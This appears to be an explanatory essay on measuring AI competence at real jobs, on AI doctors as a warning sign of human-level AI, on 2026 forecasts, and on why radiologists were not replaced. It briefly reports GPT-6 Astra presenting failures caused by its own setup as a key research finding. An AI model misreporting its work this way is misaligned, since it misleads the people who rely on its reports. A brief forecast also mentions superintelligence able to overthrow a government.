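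Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report much higher success in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They asked experienced workers to judge AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. The workers rated 60% of the responses usable without edits, and 27% better than an average worker's. Success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study left out purely physical tasks. The study also included only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that AI would save at least a tenth of the time. The two results do not conflict, because a written answer to a suitable task is easier to get right than a complete project with drawings, sound and working files.

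Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own office work, which is closer to a typical desk job than ring design is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the models' work against the standards they set for employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. That average overstates how close the work was to publishable, since Hong and colleagues would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

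Poor judgement caused much of the models' trouble. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A doctor could make a similar mistake by diagnosing a disease from a faulty blood sample. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

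Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met its standard for employees. The six included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional results that match industry standards. Both assessments could be accurate, since a model may match the standard for a single well-specified document and still fail to plan and carry out a research project. Epoch's staff are only one small group of professionals, but its test comes closer to measuring whether an employer could hand over the work.

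### A profile of mental abilities

Another approach measures the abilities that many jobs require instead of the jobs themselves. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, based on a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests. It then combines the results from each area into a percentage score. GPT-5 scored about 57% in 2025, and current models would probably score well above that.

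GPT-5's abilities were uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the systems tested in 2024–2025 were strong in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. A patient's record can partly make up for an AI doctor's poor memory, because every clinician writes down what the next one needs. Much of what people gradually learn in other jobs is never written down, such as which client always pays late or which colleague to ask about a broken spreadsheet.

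An average can hide a gap that would make a system useless. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore recalculates the score using several kinds of average that give more weight to the weakest areas. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine areas and 10% in memory. Its ordinary average is 82%, its geometric mean is 72% and its harmonic mean is 50%. Combining a range of such averages lowered GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. The lower figure is a better guide to jobs that need all ten abilities, but too harsh for jobs where a notebook or a colleague can fill the gap.

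*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* compares a system with a sample of people on each of ten mental faculties instead of giving it a single score. A system could exceed the human median on nine faculties and still fall short on one. Even a perfect score on the 2025 definition would not show that a system can do everything a doctor does. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical and sensory areas, including touch and movement.

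### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

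As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, h is the length at which success is 50%, and b is the slope, or how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Take a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1. For a two-hour task, t/h is 0.25, so P is 1/1.25, or 80%. To reach 99%, t/h has to be 1/99, which gives a task of about five minutes. The slope matters as much as the horizon to anyone who needs high reliability:

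| Slope b, with h = 8 hours | Length for 80% success | Length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 1 | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 4 hours | 48 minutes |

The five-minute figure is an extrapolation, because the fit depends mainly on tasks that models pass only some of the time, and few of those have success rates near 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. In a set of 100 tasks, one wrong answer key would limit a perfect model's score to 99%.

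The shape of the curve for short tasks is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time a task takes humans is generally a good guide to its difficulty for AI, but that the relationship bends between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that includes the five-minute estimate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The success rate would then halve with every eight hours of task length, and would be 99% for tasks of about seven minutes. The two curves differ more on long tasks. An agent would complete a 40-hour task 17% of the time under METR's formula but only 3% of the time under the half-life curve.

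GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its reliability varied from task to task. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A hospital would therefore want to know which tasks the model always fails.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. With a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 1, a model would reach an 80% success rate on ten-hour tasks and 99% on tasks of about 24 minutes.

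Horizons this long are hard to measure. In January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

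The horizon is also weak evidence of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of METR's tasks concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions that need no knowledge of the workplace. METR rejects the idea that AI with an 8-hour horizon could automate every job with an 8-hour day.

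### Would the formula work in medicine?

There appears to be no published time horizon for medical tasks. METR has found similar growth in several other fields, but the horizons themselves differ widely, so a one-week horizon in software could correspond to a horizon of minutes or months in another field.

Longer medical tasks may not be harder for AI. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer work, GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that take longer than about 2 hours 40 minutes. But on the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall with length. The models fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

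Mertens and colleagues found that success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, equivalent to a slope of about 0.12 in METR's formula. Their pooled curve reaches 50% success at about 100 hours, but it would reach 80% only for tasks that take less than three seconds. Summarizing such a system as having a 100-hour horizon would be misleading. The slope also varied by type of job, and in about half of the job types the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

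In medicine, tasks that take doctors longer are probably harder for AI in some kinds of work but not in others. Recognising that chest pain comes from a torn aorta may take a doctor a few minutes, while writing a discharge summary takes longer and is much easier for a language model. In work with medical records, though, longer tasks tend to be harder for agents. To measure a medical time horizon, researchers would have to time doctors on tasks such as those in PhysicianBench and then check whether the longer ones are harder for AI.

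They would also have to decide where one task ends. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however long the whole set takes. By the same rule, six months of blood pressure checks would be a series of short tasks, unless each decision depended on the results of earlier ones, as it did for the woman who became breathless after her heart attack.

### Does a good doctor make a good generalist?

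A system as competent as a doctor would arguably be close to general ability. Apart from the physical work, the woman's doctors had to get reliable facts from a frightened person, act before all the results were in, remember what they had already tried and persuade her to keep taking her tablets. Few desk jobs require much beyond these skills. If a system could do all of this unaided for thousands of different patients, we could reasonably expect it to learn accounting or project management fairly easily.

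However, this argument works only if "as competent as a doctor" means more than matching doctors on tests. Systems have outscored doctors on exams, written cases, text consultations and short tasks in a patient's record. Developers can raise those scores with medical search tools, simulated patients and training on clinical tasks, none of which teaches a model to plan an experiment or design a building. A product made this way could therefore match doctors on the tests and still be of little use to an architect.

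The opposite claim, that high medical scores can coexist with failure at ordinary jobs, has direct support from models that took both kinds of test:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| HealthBench, answers to health questions | 88.0 out of 100 | 77.0 out of 100 |
| GDPval, specified office tasks | On a par with professionals | Probably better than GPT-5.2 |
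| Remote Labor Index, whole projects | 2.5% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.2 was better at the medical tests, while Opus 4.6 was better at the freelance projects. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that excellent medical answers do not guarantee the ability to finish a client's project.

The last row includes tasks that most doctors could not do either, such as producing a 3D model of a ring or animating an advertisement, and nobody would doubt their general intelligence because of that. Epoch's tasks are a more reasonable test for a desk worker, and the newest models failed those too. A doctor who took a job at Epoch would also do badly in the first week, but would then improve with experience and correction. This ability to learn an unfamiliar job is probably the most important thing that a medical score leaves out. It depends on long-term memory, where the 2025 profile found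 a critical weakness.

The gap is also shrinking quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, and models more capable than Fable 5 have appeared since. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps. He adds that, besides computer work, most jobs involve other people and the physical world.

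## AI doctors as a warning sign of human-level AI

An AI system as capable as a doctor could be a warning sign that human-level AI is near, if such a system would also be close to doing most desk jobs. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made this argument in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview from that October, explains that he made it because he was tired of speculation about dates and wanted observable warning signals.

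### Etzioni's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI will pass visible milestones before it reaches human level. Etzioni compared them to the canaries that warned coal miners of bad air.
2. AI had not passed any of them by 2020, so human-level AI was still far away.
3. After AI passes one, there will be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.
4. Until then, worrying about human-level AI distracts from existing problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination in credit scoring.

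The first step concerns only the order of events, while the third also requires a long gap between them. An AI doctor could therefore arrive before human-level AI, as Etzioni expected, and still leave too little time to prepare.

He proposed four milestones:

- **Framing its own learning problems:** A learner driver decides to work on parallel parking, notices that the angle was wrong and tries again. In machine learning, people did nearly all of this for the machine.
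- **Driving:** A car would have to drive itself as well as a person does, including in unusual situations.
- **Practising medicine:** An AI doctor would interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. It would have to approximate doctors' abilities "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances", but would not have to pass for human.
- **Conversation:** An AI would have to hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. When Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, Alexa had no answer.

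Etzioni rejected victories at games such as Go as warning signs because people had framed the problem and designed the solution. AlphaZero learned world-class Go in a few hours, but its scope did not broaden much in the next few years. He also rejected the full Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation, because a machine that passed would already have reached human level and the warning would come too late. His interviewer, John Etchemendy, objected that programs can pass such tests by changing the subject. Etzioni replied that he meant a much stricter test, starting with the full SAT, the US college admissions exam.

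A useful milestone therefore has to be too broad for a special-purpose program to reach, but still well short of human level. The AI doctor may not meet the second condition, because the more completely it matches a human doctor, the more Etzioni's objection to the Turing test applies to it.

### Replies to Etzioni

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, reprinted the article with comments in *Response to Oren Etzioni*. He agreed that an AI doctor would need very general intelligence and that human-level AI would not be far away once one existed. Unlike Etzioni, he concluded that preparation has to start before the milestone. He compared waiting to a government refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic is already spreading.

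Etzioni had also likened planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on even a tiny probability. Kokotajlo answered that people wear seat belts even though a car accident on any given day was far less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. This is a good answer to the objection about tiny probabilities. His point about timing is less conclusive, because "not far away" could mean two years or fifteen. Etzioni never specified how long "ample time" was, and Kokotajlo said only that preparation would take "several" years and perhaps many.

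A second reply, from Englander (2020) in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, is that safety concerns might prevent anyone from deploying AI even if it had a doctor's capabilities. Someone watching hospitals for AI doctors could then miss the milestone. Englander also saw reason for optimism if AI doctors and self-driving cars did reach everyday use, because their developers would already have solved limited versions of the safety problem, although those solutions might not work for more general systems.

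Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned the idea of an agreed warning in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to the fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

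He argued that no AI milestone would work like this, because people can always dispute what it means. The first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mainly that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. If an AI diagnoses patients better than doctors do, a sceptic can likewise conclude that diagnosis needs less intelligence than people thought.

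Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to know when human-level AI was close. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. These are selected cases, and Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "decades" when the answer really was decades, but they show that inventors can misjudge how hard their own problem is. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. One said that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what "it" refers to, like Etzioni's question to Alexa. Within months, a new method had reached about 70%.

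One reader of the essay responded that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. This suggests that governments and companies could partly remedy the problem by deciding in advance what they will do when AI passes a given test. They would still have to agree on the test, but they would have less to argue about once AI passed it.

### Milestones that unlock others

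Etzioni chose his milestones by judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a systematic way to find them, in three steps:

1. Ask experts from many fields what current AI cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack.
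2. Have the experts draw a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

As a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to identify three possible early warnings. The interviews covered what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically relevant mental tasks. The first warning is the ability to represent the separate parts of a situation and recombine them, which the two researchers thought would help with grammar and mathematics. The second is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, reuse it and revise it as new information arrives. The third is reasoning about things nobody can see directly, such as another person's intentions. The researchers drew the links between capabilities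 themselves and call the resulting map "far from definitive".

A small invented map for medicine shows how the method works:

| Milestone | What it would help to unlock | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible memory | Follow-up over months; long tasks in records; learning from mistakes | 3 |
| Recognising its own uncertainty | Asking for missing facts; consulting a colleague at the right time | 2 |
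| Consulting a colleague at the right time | General practice without supervision | 1 |
| Follow-up over months | General practice without supervision | 1 |
| Expert reading of ECGs | Faster detection of heart attacks | 1 |
| General practice without supervision | Nothing else on this map | 0 |

Flexible memory is the best warning sign because it has the most arrows leading to other milestones. Consulting a colleague has only one, but it is a bottleneck if no system can practise safely without it. Expert ECG reading is valuable to patients but is little help in forecasting what will come next.

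The AI doctor is at the end of the map. Many abilities lead to it, but it leads to few others, so its arrival would mainly confirm earlier progress. That makes it a poor early warning by Cremer and Whittlestone's criteria, which supports Kokotajlo's complaint.

They acknowledge that their own candidates have a weakness too, since the method assumes a delay between one milestone and the next, and some milestones could unlock the rest very quickly. Flexible memory may be one of these. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) still considers it a gap in current models. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. Kokotajlo expects such limitations to disappear fairly quickly once AI automates AI research. If he is right, the warning that matters most for medicine could come only shortly before human-level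 AI.

### The AI doctor in December 2026

Etzioni's description of an AI doctor is specific enough to check part by part:

| Part of the job | Evidence by December 2026 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview patients | In text chats with actors, AMIE collected information about as well as doctors; it has also questioned real patients under supervision | Largely, by text |
| Consider complications | AMIE's first-visit plans for simulated patients beat doctors' plans, but agents often fail long tasks that combine planning with work in records | Partly |
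| Consult other doctors | Agents can write referrals but sometimes fail to place them, and models cannot reliably signal when they are unsure | No |
| Do a wide range of tasks | Models answer questions across every specialty, but they cannot examine a patient by touch | Only the work done through text |
| Handle unanticipated circumstances | All the models in one safety study gave worse advice after researchers changed details that should not have mattered | No |

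The third row is the easiest to overlook. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a consultation among five doctors, but they share the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes. A human doctor, by contrast, phones a cardiologist for knowledge the doctor lacks.

On a strict reading, then, AI has not reached the milestone. A more generous reader could say it did so in 2025, when MAI-DxO far outscored doctors on hard diagnostic cases, or will do so whenever regulators allow more than small trials. One such trial, in Utah, lets a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). As Yudkowsky predicted, the date is open to argument. Englander's warning also fits the evidence, since the systems with the broadest medical skills have mostly worked in simulations or under supervision.

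There has been more progress on two of Etzioni's other milestones. Chatbots can now hold a substantive conversation on almost any topic, including a patient's symptoms. Framing learning problems, which Etzioni considered the most interesting of the four milestones, also shows signs of progress. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is the company's own, and leading research is not quite the same as deciding what is worth learning. But in 2020 Etzioni wrote that machines could not even remotely replicate these abilities.

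### Mathematics before general practice

In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics before any system practised general medicine by itself. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that the proof passed several proof-checking programs.

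Many people would have expected the reverse order, because there are far more competent family doctors than mathematicians who could hope to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Etzioni did not include mathematics among his milestones. In the 2020 interview he said that people had wrongly taken a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic as a sign that human-level intelligence was close.

Whether AI reached medicine or mathematics first depends on what counts as an AI doctor. Medicine came first if the standard is outscoring physicians on difficult diagnoses, a result Microsoft announced in June 2025. If an AI doctor must handle any case a clinic receives without supervision, mathematics came first. How hard each field is for people explains little of this order. Proofs, like code, are much easier to check than treatments, and a model can attempt thousands of them without harming anyone or needing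 regulatory approval.

None of this refutes Etzioni's first step, since he claimed that an AI doctor would come before human-level AI and made no prediction about mathematics. But it weakens the reasoning behind that step, which is that a doctor's job is an intermediate stage because doing it is easier than doing everything a human can do. If ease of checking matters more than breadth, AI could master many other professions before it practises medicine unsupervised.

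Patel argues that AI research will follow mathematics. Laboratories mostly want methods that measurably improve their models, and they can test a new method without understanding why it works. He therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers first and the best experts in every other field soon afterwards. In that sequence, a complete AI doctor would be a product of human-level AI, so it could not be an early sign of it.

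There are reasons to doubt the comparison. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. AI research may need these abilities more than Patel assumes, and a large training experiment takes far longer to check than a proof. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a million-dollar reward) without the abilities Ord describes. This is a strong point about well-defined problems, but it does not show how much of AI research is well defined.

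The lack of a complete AI doctor is less reassuring if AI doctors might not arrive before human-level AI. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that human-level AI will arrive within two years. They think there is a 90% chance that AI doctors would already be at work if it were that close, and a 5% chance if it were not. Seeing no AI doctors should then lower their estimate from 20% to about 3%. If they change the 90% to 30% because the order is uncertain, the same observation lowers the estimate only to about 16%. Etzioni's second step, which infers a distant date from the absence of milestones, assumes that the milestones come first, and the events of 2026 have made that less certain.

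### How much time is "ample"?

In November 2026, several forecasters published dates for when AI would exceed human experts. A human-level general system is a lower standard, so it would presumably arrive by those dates or earlier.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
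| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project also expects an earlier milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", in 2027. A company would rather have this system and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world without it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume for both forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They conclude that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution.

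That number surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching it by November. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had reported that their dates had barely changed. Several simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods agree partly because they use overlapping data, some of it reported by Anthropic staff. METR said it would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a range wide enough to change the forecast considerably.

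The group's record is another reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with a scenario they had helped write. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. At 75%, a development forecast to take a year would take 16 months. They had been too optimistic about speed, but not by enough to make their new forecast easy to dismiss.

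Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about what happens after AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo expects a feedback loop in which better AI finds better methods, which produce still better AI, even with the same computers and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil considers the evidence for this loop too weak to give it a high probability. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 above 50%. Others expect progress at least as fast. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development.

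If the AI Futures Project is right, the AI doctor milestone would not leave "ample time" to prepare for human-level AI. No system had fully passed that milestone by December 2026, so if one passed it in 2027, human-level AI might follow within months or arrive at the same time. Erdil's median date could leave more than a decade, which might be enough. But his forecast does not support Etzioni's claim, because Etzioni promised ample time without qualification. A one-in-five chance of AI that surpasses every expert within about two years is too high for anyone to postpone preparation. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think society needs a realistic plan.

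Etzioni could fairly point out that AI reached the conversation milestone first. GPT-4 could hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic in 2023, so anyone who took that as the warning has already had more than three years to prepare. The safeguards he expected have not appeared in that time. Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make its goals match what people intend). Preparation was supposed to begin with the first milestone, but few people treated a fluent chatbot as the signal.

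## Forecasts that AI would replace radiologists and other clinicians

Four years before Etzioni proposed the AI doctor as a warning sign, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that software would interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images better than radiologists, and concluded that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years after his forecast, the United States has more radiologists and pays them more. Commentators often cite the forecast as an example of how not to predict AI's effect on jobs, but Hinton's prediction about what the software would be able to do has proved more accurate.

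### What Hinton said in 2016

Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. *Is the Singularity Near*, an essay on a website about MRI, quotes him most fully. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would outperform radiologists within five years because it would gain much more experience. He allowed that it might take ten years, but added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

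The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew the subject of the prediction well, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans patients would need and who would pay for them. Hinton set no date for radiologists to lose their jobs, although he implied that they would by comparing them to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff.

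Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, told The Economist that a radiologist might be in greater danger of being replaced by a machine than the radiologist's own assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports that Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital disagreed that November, telling radiologists that AI would augment their profession, not make it obsolete.

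### Did AI become the better reader?

By Hinton's five-year deadline, narrow tools had beaten radiologists in tests at finding particular problems, though reading a whole X-ray is a broader task. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

Hinton's ten-year deadline passed in 2026. That February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, and radiologists objected (Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*). Amodei's claim goes further than the evidence. AI matches or beats radiologists on many single findings, but the best general-purpose model at the end of 2025 was still well behind them on one set of difficult cases. Newer models may have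 closed much of that gap. So Hinton was largely right about specific findings, but his prediction about reading scans in general remains unproven.

### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The advice to stop training radiologists has aged much worse. Becoming a radiologist in the US takes about five years after medical school, and usually another year or two of subspecialty training, according to The New Republic. If hospitals had admitted no trainees from 2017 onwards, the country would be short five years' worth of new radiologists by 2026. At about 1,100 a year, that is about 5,500 people, or roughly one in seven of the current workforce.

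Despite these forecasts, the number of radiologists registered with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 (ITN (2024)). Much of this growth only kept up with the population. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5 between 2010 and 2022. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400 in 2025 while adopting over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

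Radiologists' average pay also rose 9% in a year, to $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* gives a lower median of $420,860, partly because the bureau's wage data leave out the self-employed. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open radiology posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days.

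Those vacancies result from departures as well as demand. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. In a workforce of 36,000, that increase means about 500 more departures a year. Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have.

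### Why better reading did not cut employment

Radiologists do more than read scans. In autumn 2012 an observer followed 14 of them around three hospitals in the Vancouver area (AuntMinnie's *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*). The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, according to Health Imaging. They also supervised examinations, taught trainees and advised other doctors.

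That share is probably too low for many radiologists today. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averaged the Vancouver results with those of a second study and got 66.7%, although this figure includes performing procedures as well as reading images. One reader of Mousa's article commented that many radiologists now work entirely from home, with almost no patient contact.

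Conversation with patients explains very little of the continued demand for radiologists. Amodei suggested that they are still in demand because they walk patients through their scans, but in Langlotz's figures they spent 0.2% of their time communicating with patients, or about a minute in a ten-hour day. The observations behind that figure are old, but the job would have to have changed enormously since then for Amodei's description to be typical.

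Rising demand is a stronger explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton now gives demand as the first reason his forecast failed, arguing that doctors order more scans when AI makes them cheaper to interpret. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa describes a Vancouver hospital where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the change. No radiologists lost their jobs. Across the US, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

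But AI has probably caused little of the recent growth. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that new imaging algorithms need so much oversight and validation that they have not yet eased workloads. If AI has barely reduced the cost of reading a scan, it cannot have greatly increased the number of scans. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage are more likely causes.

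AI has saved little time partly because most radiology tools are narrow. About 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A tool's accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its test data.

Some readings are also so quick that automating them would save little time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* covers Norway's breast screening programme, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The 438,484 initial readings took an average of 41 seconds each, or about 5,000 hours in total. Software that did all of them would save the equivalent of roughly three full-time radiologists in the whole country.

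Keeping a radiologist alongside the software could in principle catch more disease. Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, only 0.5% of nodules would escape both. Real teams have done worse because people rely on the software. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast specialists who used computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, compared with 68% for those without prompts. Earlier mammography software looked good in trials, and by 2010 US clinics were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But a large study of community clinics found that it led to 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

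Payment rules would keep radiologists involved even if the software were better. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI report these scans alone would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee.

Using AI to read scans without physician review might also mean losing insurance cover. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one software fault could harm many patients. According to Mousa, standard contracts now often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

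These rules explain why hospitals still need radiologists, but not why they want more of them. A radiologist who only approved AI reports could get through far more scans in a day and still meet Medicare's requirements. Hospitals needed more radiologists because the number of scans grew while AI saved little time on each one.

### The arithmetic of time and demand

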